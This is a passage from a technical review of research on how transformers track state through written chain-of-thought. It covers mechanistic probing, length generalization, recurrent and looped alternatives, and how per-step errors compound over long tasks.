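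Prompts 1 and 2 lead to the same state. They share three neurons out of five, so their compression is 0.6. Prompts 1 and 3 start from the same state but lead to different ones. They share one neuron out of seven, so their distinction is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. In a perfect automaton, prompts 1 and 2 would activate the same neurons, and prompt 3 would activate none of them.

The trained model came close to this, averaging 0.991 on A5. The researchers report averages of 0.992 and 0.997 for the other two groups, and they found the same structure in GPT-2 large, a bigger model.

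The A5 figure is hard to interpret because it combines both measures. If it covers all pairs of the 3,600 combinations, only about one pair in 60 has the same next state, so perfect distinction with a compression of just 0.45 would also give 0.991. However, the researchers say that a plot of all the pairs shows values near 1 throughout, which suggests that compression was high as well.

Even perfect scores would not show how the model finds the next state. In these tasks the next state is also the next token, which the last layer helps choose. Any model that chooses correctly must have different activations for different states by that point, whether it used the last written state or worked everything out from the updates. High compression also means that the last layer's activity no longer depends on which combination led to the state. The researchers had to change the text to find out where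 the state came from.

### Leaving out states

Written reasoning often skips steps, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples that randomly left out some of the intermediate states. Probes at the last written state could find the next three states. According to their preprint, the later states became readable in higher layers. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the probe for the one after it fell to nearly zero. So the model seems to take the steps one after another in successive layers. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of this method in models that never wrote their states, but those models had to track up to 100 updates in a single pass, rather than two or three.

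In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gradually removed written states until none were left, and found signs of a different method. Their models tracked 15 to 25 updates to counters modulo n or to a row of three objects. Many four-layer models still gave the right final state, and even one-layer models sometimes did. With about the same number of parameters, wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones, which would be surprising if each layer computed one state. All these tasks are in TC0, so A5 may still require a more sequential method.

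Removing the written states also made the models less reliable on inputs whose total was unusually high or low. Models that wrote every state did almost as well on these inputs as on others.

Random gaps may be easier to learn than regular ones. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models trained to write only every k-th state of A5 stayed at chance. Depth can't fully explain this failure, because models of the same depth tracked about 30 elements in one pass when trained with a label for every position. Random gaps leave some neighboring states in place, so Zhang and colleagues' model was still trained on examples of single updates, which probably helped it learn the rule.

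### Changing the written states

If the model relies on the last written state, an error in that state should matter much more than an error in an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues gave the model prompts with incorrect states and checked whether it could still write the correct next state.

| Incorrect state | Accuracy on the next state |
|---|---|
| any except the last | almost perfect |
| the last | 0.017 |
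| the last, after training on such errors | 0.896 |

The model evidently stopped using earlier states once it had a newer one, so only the last written state was causally used.

When that state was incorrect, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the same as guessing. A model that correctly applied the rule to the incorrect state would score 0, because the same update never takes two different states to the same result. We therefore can't tell from the low accuracy whether the model continued correctly from the error or made another mistake. Either way, it didn't recompute the true state from the list of updates, although the whole list was still in the text.

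Training on incorrect last states largely fixed the problem. The retrained model can look up the correct last state in its activations from the previous position, and it did not learn to start again from the updates. Suppose the correct states are ABCDE, BCADE and CABDE, and the researchers replace BCADE with some other row. The model had already computed BCADE at the previous position, where ABCDE is the current token, to predict what came next, and that result is still in the activations there.

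Probes and masking support this explanation. The incorrect state stayed readable through most of the layers, but in the last layer a probe found the correct next state with 94.3% accuracy. When the researchers masked the last layer's attention to the previous position, the probe's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same masking made little difference in a model that had not been trained on errors.

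This repair works because the researchers changed the text after the model had computed the correct state. If the model makes the error itself, the activations at the previous position will probably contain the same error. The 0.896 therefore doesn't show that the model can recover from its own mistakes.

### Longer sequences

The last test used models trained on sequences of up to 20 elements. Zhang and colleagues removed the transformer's position codes for this test because, with the usual codes, the transformer hardly worked on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

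| Length | Transformer writing its states | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.868 | 1 |
| 23 | 0.527 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

This is the reverse of the mixing test, where the transformer succeeded and the LSTM failed. The transition rule is the same at step 23 as at step 3, so a model that had learned the rule and could always find the right update should get both steps right. The LSTM never has to find an update in earlier text, because it receives each one at the step that uses it.

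Activity in the last layer also changed beyond the training length, with a smaller share of the most active neurons belonging to the correct state. On sequences only slightly longer than those in training, this share rose again over the final steps, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that activating the wrong neurons is the main cause of the failure. They did not test whether attention was fetching the wrong updates, which seems a more likely cause.

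### The rule in the network, the state in the text

These results suggest that the network's weights contain the transition rule, while the text holds the current state and the list of updates. At each step, attention brings one update to the last written state, and the late MLPs compute the next state. This explains why the model handled new mixtures of updates, and why one incorrect token at a critical position was enough to make it fail.

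The division was less strict in two models. The one trained with gaps worked through some states in its layers without writing them, and the one trained on errors used a state stored in its activations when the text was wrong. Both still applied the same rule, but they depended less on having a correct state as their current token.

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar circuit in smaller transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. These models wrote out every step of copying a binary sequence, tracking its parity, or repeatedly applying a formula modulo 11. The first layer attended to the marker at the end of the input, which let the model compute how many steps it had taken. The second layer then attended to the next input element, and its MLP computed the new state. Removing either attention pattern made performance almost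 random.

To test directly where the rule is, they also took a model trained to copy and retrained only its second-layer MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, with its attention unchanged. So at least for these two tasks, the part of the network that finds the update is largely separate from the part that applies the rule. In other cases, the rule was spread over the MLP, parts of the second attention layer and the final conversion to token scores.

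Training can also produce other circuits. When the vectors were short, some of Cabannes and colleagues' models copied each input element to its neighbor and then attended only to every second input position. A one-layer model learned to write correct parity steps, even though the usual circuit needs two layers. Zhang and colleagues used one-layer models to compare architectures, so the circuit in their 12-layer model can't be the only way to solve these tasks.

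Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, found that a one-layer model's attention concentrated on the same two sources of information, the last answer and the next update. In their tasks each update names the variables it connects, so the model can find the next one by name without keeping count. How far beyond the training length the models worked depended on the group and how it acted on the states.

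*Ceiling of a Task* comes closest to repeating Zhang and colleagues' study, but examines only the models' answers. Its models fell to chance without their chain of thought, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Models trained this way on 32 elements of A5 scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chain of thought and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

None of these other studies measures compression or distinction, so the most specific evidence for an internal automaton comes from Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Those models were trained on one task, with the rule built into every example, whereas a general-purpose model has to get the rule from its instructions. *Ceiling of a Task* gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, the A5 problem as a series of rotations of an object, with every possible result listed in the prompt. When the model could reason in writing,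 it got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. When its reasoning was replaced by filler, it got at most 3%.

Having one token for each state also makes the task unusually simple. The model can read the whole state from its current token and write the next state in one prediction. The contents of seven boxes would take many tokens, so the model would have to gather the state from several positions, then write the new state over several passes while keeping track of which parts it had already updated. Group updates are always reversible, so an error in the state never disappears by itself, whereas overwriting a variable in a program would erase an earlier error in its value.

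## Learning the update rule and applying it to longer sequences

Transformers that write every state often fail on sequences just longer than any they trained on, as Zhang and colleagues' models did. In principle, though, a model that has learned the update rule from short sequences could apply it to sequences of any length.

Part of the difficulty is finding the next update. If a text lists three swaps and then the states, the swap the model needs is always three tokens before its current position. With ten swaps, it is ten tokens before. A model that trains on one length can therefore learn to look back a fixed distance, which is wrong for every other length. To handle any length, it has to track how many states it has written and find the swap with the matching number.

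The model can also use more of the text than it should. The next state depends only on the last state and one update, but the model can attend to all the earlier states, and their number shows its position in the sequence. Within the training lengths, a method that relies on such clues can be as accurate as the update rule, so the training data doesn't favor the rule.

A recurrent network has neither problem because it has to incorporate each update as it arrives. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this an "induction bias", after proofs by induction, which also repeat a single step.

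### How much data each format needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how much training data transformers need without this bias. Their main task was addition with a modulus, where the state is the running sum. For the numbers 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and modulus 5, the states are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. For each combination of modulus, length and format, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. They tested the models on new sequences of the same lengths as in training, so this part of the study does not show whether the models can handle longer ones.

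The table shows how many training sequences a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM needed for modulus 5, with lengths from 2 to 20.

| Model | Answer only | States after the input | A state beside each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not learned | 1,700 | 2,000,000 |
| LSTM | not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

The transformer needed about 1,200 times as much data when the states were placed beside the input, where it could not read them back. The LSTM needed about 850 times as much when the states came after the input, probably because it then had to remember the whole input before writing the first state. When trained only on the final answer, neither model learned this task. The LSTM did learn parity for lengths up to 20 from 64 sequences, but the transformer never learned it at that length.

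When the training data includes the states, longer sequences should make learning easier because each one contains more examples of the rule. With a state beside each token, raising the maximum length from 5 to 30 reduced the number of sequences the LSTM needed from 153 to 47. For the transformer that wrote its states, the number rose from 148 to 1,700.

The transformer could learn the rule itself from little data. When every sequence had exactly 30 numbers, it needed only 34 sequences. Those contain about 1,000 steps, and addition modulo 5 has only 25 cases. It presumably needed the rest of the 1,700 sequences to learn to find the right number when the input length varied.

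In another condition, the transformer learned little from short sequences about long ones. The researchers filled the training set in order of length, starting with all the sequences of length 2. To handle lengths up to 10, the transformer that wrote its states needed 2.4 million sequences. That is almost exactly the number of sequences of length 2 to 9, so it apparently had to train on all of them and on some of length 10. The LSTM with a state beside each token needed 148 sequences, none with more than four numbers.

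### The sharing factor

To measure how far training on one length helps with others, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a *sharing factor*:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here Nₙ is the number of sequences that a separate model needs to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number that one model needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L.

Suppose separate models for lengths 2, 3 and 4 need 100, 150 and 200 sequences, or 450 in total. If one model can learn all three lengths from 150 sequences, the sharing factor is 3, and training on each length has helped the model learn the others. If it needs 450, the factor is 1, and combining the lengths has saved no data. If it needs 1,500, the factor is 0.3, and training three separate models would take less data.

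For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, transformers with a chain of thought had a sharing factor of 0.28. A model trained only on length 5 needed 33 sequences, and one trained only on length 10 needed 30. If the other lengths were similar, the nine separate models needed around 300 sequences in total, while the joint model needed about 1,100. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1 with a state beside each token, but only about 1 with a chain of thought. The same pattern held for rearrangements of five objects, and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia.

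Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret a sharing factor below 1 as interference, in which the solutions for different lengths compete for the model's capacity. A simpler possibility is that each separate model has an easier task, because the update it needs is always the same distance back, while the joint model has to learn to search for it. The sharing factor alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the transformer did not learn a single rule that it could reuse efficiently at every length.

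Models with high sharing factors also tended to succeed on longer sequences. At twice the maximum training length, the transformers performed at about chance in every format, while the LSTM with a state beside each token was nearly perfect in most settings. The transformers' failure is less informative than it looks, though, because they used learned position codes like GPT-2's, and the codes for the later positions had not been trained.

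### Finding the update by name

The search is much easier if the model can find updates by name, as in the tasks of Huang and colleagues. Their input consists of clauses such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), where each g is an update. So after writing the value of x₁, the model looks for the clause that uses x₁. When the researchers shuffled the clauses, a trained model's attention still went to the right ones.

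For such tasks, a one-layer transformer with no position codes can provably learn from very short problems and then solve much longer ones. The feed-forward block first learns to apply single updates. It is then frozen while the attention is trained on two-step problems. If the vocabulary contains d symbols, the trained model can handle problems with up to about dᶜ steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1, with an error rate that shrinks as d grows.

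The proof assumes that d is very large, that training changes only the parts of the attention matrix that compare variable names, and that the model's output scores are capped. It also measures the accuracy of each step with the correct earlier states in the text, so it does not cover what happens after a mistake.

The length of problem the model can solve depends on how sharply its attention focuses on the two clauses it needs, the next update and the last state. Suppose each of them gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other clause. At the last step of a two-step problem, the two other clauses together get 0.1% of the attention. At the last step of a 100-step problem, the 198 other clauses get 9%, and with 1,000 steps the share rises to 50%. If the two needed clauses each got only ten times as much weight as any other, the other clauses would already get 47% with ten steps.

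Whether training makes attention this sharp depends on the algebra of the task. In addition modulo 6, exactly one update leads from any given state to any other. The theorem guarantees a large increase in length for actions of this kind, which are called *simply transitive*. The action is not simply transitive when the task is to follow one object as arbitrary rearrangements move it among five places, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements move an object from place 2 to place 4. For such tasks, the researchers prove only that a model can go from one length to twice that length.

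Whether a task is simply transitive depends on the state as well as the group. If the state is the order of the whole row, exactly one rearrangement leads from any order to any other, so this task is simply transitive even though it uses the same 120 rearrangements.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference this way: when many updates have the same effect on the current state, attention to the wrong clause can still produce the right answer, which weakens the training signal for sharpening attention. But a random clause would give the right answer about equally often in both of their tasks, one time in six for addition modulo 6 and one time in five for the object, so this can't be the whole explanation for their experiments. Their proof also points to another difference. For rearrangements, the feed-forward block responds much more strongly to the right update than to the right state,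 which makes it harder to balance attention between the two.

Models trained on five steps were almost perfect at 160 steps of addition modulo 6, even though they had to continue from their own written states. But on the object task, they generalized only to modestly longer sequences.

The researchers closed the gap with self-training. They had the five-step model write solutions to ten-step problems, trained it on those solutions, and then repeated the process with 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect on the object task at up to 160 steps. This works because a model that is reliable at twice its training length can produce correct training data for that length. An unreliable model would be trained on its own errors.

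These results show that a transformer can learn to apply a rule in writing to sequences far longer than those it was trained on. But this success depends largely on the variable names, which a plain list of swaps lacks.

### Hiding the earlier states

Earlier written states can mislead a model even when it can find each update by name. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tested this with a graph of 24 nodes arranged in one or two rings. The model had to follow the links from one node to decide whether they led to another. It was trained on problems with six links and tested on problems with 12. The test inputs were no longer than the training inputs, and the model could find each link by the name of the node. A transformer with an ordinary scratchpad learned the six-link problems perfectly but still failed on those with 12.

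Their remedy is an *inductive scratchpad*, which hides everything except the question and the latest state. It also renumbers the positions, as if the latest state came directly after the question. The model then computes

s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1])

where Q is the question, s[k] is the state after k steps and g is the rule the model has learned. Step 12 looks just like step 2, so the number of earlier steps can't affect the result. With this format, the model could follow more links than it had in training.

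The gains were smaller when the input also got longer. On parity, models trained on up to 30 digits worked for up to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18. Another generalized from 4 digits to 26 by shifting the two numbers after each step, which presumably kept the next pair of digits in the same place. All these versions needed random spaces or other random tokens added to the input.

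So hiding the earlier states seems to solve one problem without helping the model find the next update. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, because their models already ignored every written state except the last and still failed on longer sequences.

### Writing states between the updates

A model can avoid the search if it writes each state as soon as it has read the update. For the three swaps, the text would read: swap 1–2, BACDE, swap 2–3, BCADE, swap 1–3, ACBDE. The next update always comes right after the latest state, however long the sequence is. The model can also read these states again, which it can't do in the format with a state beside each token.

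In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write such notes while it reads. After each piece of input, the model can either start a note or continue to the next piece. For a program that begins with e = 3 and then increases e by 1, it inserts a note that e is now 4 before reading the next line. They compared this method with answering directly and with writing a scratchpad after reading the whole input. The table gives accuracy in percent on sequences longer than those in training.

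| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Answer only | Scratchpad | Self-Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with numbers | 2–100 statements | 101–200 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 |
| Program with true/false values | 3–8 statements | 9–19 | 71.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| Type of chess piece | up to 80 moves | 81 or more | 82.9 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The large gain on the first task can't be due only to where the states were written. The scratchpad model also had to copy the whole program and insert the states in the right places, and it got only 72.2% right even at the training lengths, compared with 95.5% for Self-Notes. On the chess task, the scratchpad model did as well as Self-Notes.

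The small gain on true/false programs shows that a nearby update is not always enough. Each statement in these programs combines the values of variables defined earlier, so the model may still have to search far back for those values. With the swaps, the last state contains everything the model needs.

### Carrying the state without adding text

A model can also carry a state forward without adding it to the text it attends to. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, the model processes its input a few tokens at a time. A small extra block takes vectors from near the top of the network and generates a short thought in words, such as "heads" after a coin flip. Another block compresses the thought into vectors, which the model adds to the representations of the next few tokens near the bottom of the network. This creates a recurrent connection from late layers to early ones without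 lengthening the main text.

This method needs training examples that show which thought belongs at which point in the input. Because these examples provide the correct thoughts in advance, the model can train on all parts of the input at once.

The researchers tested it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on coin flips and on variables that change one another's values. They trained models on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 updates until the models reached perfect accuracy at those lengths, then tested them on sequences of up to 100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

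| Task | Method | Trained up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Chain of thought | 12.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 |
| Coin flips | Thinking States | 98.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Variables | Chain of thought | 6.8 | 35.5 | 87.8 |
| Variables | Thinking States | 33.8 | 87.2 | 97.7 |

Guessing heads or tails would be right half the time, so a score of 12.4% suggests that the chain-of-thought model often failed to give a valid answer. Thinking States also performed poorly on variables after training on only ten updates.

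Updating a state while reading is a disadvantage when the model doesn't yet know the question. In one school mathematics problem, a building has 15 floors with eight units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model worked out that 30 units were empty, but the question at the end asked for the number of empty units on each floor, which is two. On problems of this kind, Thinking States got 42.2% right, compared with 60.5% for a chain of thought. Its overall score rose to 48.7% when the question was repeated at the start of the problems it had got wrong. Self-Notes could have the same problem, since the model also writes them before it reaches the question.

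*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), short for progress-aligned recurrence, uses a loop inside the network instead. The first eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B read the whole list of swaps, the middle eight run repeatedly, and the last eight can produce an answer after any loop. The number of loops, and therefore the depth of the computation, grows with the number of swaps.

Training requires the answer after loop k to match the state after k swaps. In the three-swap example, the first loop should give BACDE, the second BCADE and the third ACBDE. After each loop, the method rescales the vectors to the size they had after the first loop, because small changes in size could otherwise build up over hundreds of loops.

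Models trained on up to 32 swaps of five objects got the whole row right 95.5% of the time after 512 swaps, averaged over six runs. The same language model trained to write every state was perfect at 32 swaps, but its accuracy fell to 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at 256. The last figure is about one in 120, the accuracy expected from guessing the order of the row.

The method needed both rescaling and training targets beyond the final answer. Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 16 swaps, then asked them which object was in one box after 256 swaps. The full method scored 99% to 100%. Without rescaling, accuracy fell to 20%, the same as guessing. With rescaling but only the final answer as a target, it was 19% to 36%.

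Another experiment suggests why models often don't learn a reusable rule. On A5, the looped models handled sequences at least 16 times their training length when they started from the ordinary language model. When they started from a model that could already track 16 updates in a single pass, they kept that solution and failed on sequences not much longer than those in training. A method that works for every training example leaves little error for further training to correct, even if it fails on slightly longer sequences.

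PAR gave inconsistent results with larger Qwen2.5 models. Average accuracy after 256 swaps ranged from 58% to 81%, although the best run at each size was perfect. The network also has to stop at the right time, because a few extra loops ruin the answer. When trained to signal that it had finished, it reached 92.9% accuracy after 512 swaps, almost the same as when it was given the correct number of loops. PAR did poorly at finding connections in a graph, where the search can spread in many directions and there is no single state for each loop to compute.

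The comparison with a chain of thought applies to only one way of writing states. Wang and colleagues' chain-of-thought model had no named updates, hidden earlier states or notes between the inputs. Huang and colleagues' one-layer models did have named updates, and went from five steps to 160 in writing, a proportionally larger increase than from 32 to 512. So a model can write its states in the text and still work on longer sequences, but it needs a reliable way to combine the right update with the right state at every step. The usual chain-of-thought format leaves the model to learn that itself.

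Loops alone do not provide this either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence greatly extends the lengths a model can handle only if the updates and their positions are represented suitably. Representing each update as a single unit gave the best results, but accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), looped transformers learned to step through the inputs and update a running result. On extremely long sequences, repeated updates made that result less reliable, and the models rarely recovered once the computation had gone wrong.

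## How errors in written states accumulate

A model that has learned the update rule will still sometimes apply it wrongly. Because each state is computed from the previous one, a single error can make every later state wrong, so long chains need a very low error rate at each step.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its probability of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

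One can also ask how many steps it takes for the success rate to fall to some level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the *horizon length*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. For example, raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

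The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real models.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the running total and write the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the model should write 88 and then 57. The totals are written states, and the model never has to search for the next update.

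Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without intermediate reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 0.955 per turn would produce that result, and the model's first-turn accuracy was well above that. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so most of the errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

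### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

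Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors. Greater size therefore largely solved the length problem but did not reduce self-conditioning. Self-conditioning probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a long record of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a probable continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of errors.

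Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may make the models less likely to simply continue the text. The chat format also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may treat each turn as a new problem. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up all the values again at every turn, which would take 5,050 additions over 100 turns instead of 100.

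Some evidence suggests that removing old text helps. When the researchers showed models without thinking only the most recent turns, the models kept going for longer. Abbe and colleagues' inductive scratchpad relies on the same principle. Removing old text works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step, but their earlier reasoning had to stay in the text, so this result doesn't show whether the training or the deletion matters more.

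Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the model has no earlier mistake to condition on. The 15-turn figure covers only error-free runs, so something else must explain it, such as the growing text. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely and recovery less likely.

A wrong state doesn't always lead to new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records with thinking turned off. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. The model applied the rule correctly to the wrong number and, like Zhang and colleagues' small model, did not recompute the true state. When Serval put the correct count before each later message,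 all 20 runs were right again within two steps.

The model also lost count in every run when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. The error rate of a step as simple as adding 1 can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text.

Models can also change a state when nothing has happened to it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that as the number of steps grew, ChatGPT more often kept an earlier error and more often turned a correct state into a wrong one without any reason in the text. It sometimes corrected a wrong state, also without a reason in the text, probably partly by chance.

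### How far deployed models get

In another test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into one message and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six additions. With thinking, the best models in 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each result if accuracy followed pⁿ.

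| Model | Additions at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

We can't infer much about serial depth from these numbers, because adding a list of numbers is in TC0 and can be done in parallel. The failures beyond six additions reflect what the models had learned rather than a limit of their layers. Written reasoning can also add numbers without following the order of events. Rezaee and colleagues tested models on a task where people on a line moved by a given number of units instead of swapping places, and found that the models collected all of one person's moves and added them up.

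Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested products of 2 × 2 matrices, which depend on the order of multiplication and are probably outside TC0 to compute. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but thinking helped a lot. Multiplying two matrices needs hardly any serial depth, so the models probably failed because each product takes several lookups, multiplications and additions.

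In September 2026, Guo, Fang and colleagues published a test closer to the swap example in *When Context Changes*. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding one item. Each operation moved the items in two, three or four slots in a cycle, but some operations were aborted or took place in a test environment and had no effect. The model had to say which item was in a given slot at the end, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 logs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, with nine more answers cut off at the output limit. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents.

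In all 31 answers that Opus completed, it worked backwards from the slot in question, identifying where the item had come from at each relevant operation. One failed answer was correct for 210 moves. At the next move, it should have gone from slot 8 to slot 14, but it stayed at slot 8 and ended with the wrong item. By then it had covered three quarters of the log, so a full trace would take about 280 moves. If that length is typical, getting 18 of 31 right corresponds to roughly one error in 500 moves.

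Much of the difficulty may be in picking out the operations that matter. Sol got none of four pilot logs right. It got all four right when Guo, Fang and colleagues removed the irrelevant operations, and also when they left these in the text but marked them as cancelled. Neither change shortened the chain of necessary updates, so its length alone can't explain Sol's failures. The researchers started a larger version of this test but ran out of credit after 18 answers, all correct.

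In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) used a task that required no search for updates and little arithmetic. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute the cryptographic hash function MD5 through a sequence of 196 tool calls. The tools did the calculations, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. With 99% accuracy per call, pⁿ predicts success in 14% of runs. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs on the same provider produced no answer. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, which is probably too low because some were unfinished development runs.

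The successful runs kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Success collapsed when the researchers deleted that reasoning, and moving the same words into the visible messages did not help. This result seems to conflict with the idea that deleting old reasoning protects a model from its mistakes. However, the two studies used different models, and gpt-oss may have learned to rely on having its reasoning in its original place.

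### Error rates that vary

An average error rate per step can be misleading about how often a model gets every step right, even if the steps are independent. Suppose the error rate averages 1% over 100 steps. If each step has the same risk, the model gets them all right about 37% of the time. If two steps each fail half the time and the others never fail, it succeeds 25% of the time, and if one step always fails, it never succeeds.

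In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted pⁿ to the accuracy of five older models on tasks with 5 to 50 steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they estimated p = 0.987 when it tracked seven variables and 0.929 when it tracked a 3 × 3 grid. The table compares the accuracy these values predict with the model's actual accuracy, in percent, over 40 trials at each length.

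| Steps | Variables, predicted | Variables, actual | Grid, predicted | Grid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 98 | 69 | 58 |
| 10 | 88 | 90 | 48 | 25 |
| 20 | 77 | 68 | 23 | 8 |
| 30 | 68 | 58 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 52 | 55 | 3 | 10 |

The formula works fairly well for the variables. On the grid, it overestimates accuracy at ten steps and underestimates it at 50. Some grid problems may be much easier than others, in which case errors appear early in the hard ones while the easy ones stay correct for longer. An answer can also be correct despite a mistake in the written steps. This was true of 21% of Claude's correct grid answers, and the figure for the whole benchmark was 14.5%.

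The error rate can also rise with the length of the problem. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked models to turn one row of objects into another by swapping neighbors. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves. At a constant error rate per move, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47%, of those that needed 30, but it solved 34%. The data fit an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each move. But the model also had to find the moves, and longer puzzles may be harder to plan, so these results don't isolate errors in tracking the row.

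*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) avoided this problem by putting the winning strategy in the prompt. In the puzzle, Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces trade places on a one-row board, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Each move was a separate call that showed the model only the current state, so earlier mistakes in the text could not influence it. The models almost never made an error on most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time in puzzles with 12 or more pieces per side. Different models had trouble with different moves, so these moves are not simply the hardest ones in the puzzle.

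Some of the failures Pai and Xian reported were just as regular. MD5 has 64 rounds, and in seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. None of the successful runs did this.

### Errors that later updates erase

Rezaee and colleagues published their evaluation in November 2025, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Besides the task with three people on a line, they used one in which three people exchange the objects in their hands and one in which switches control the lights in three rooms. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by number of updates, without and with an instruction to reason in writing. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the line and light tasks, and 0.33 on the hand task.

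| Updates | Line | Line, written | Hands | Hands, written | Lights | Lights, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

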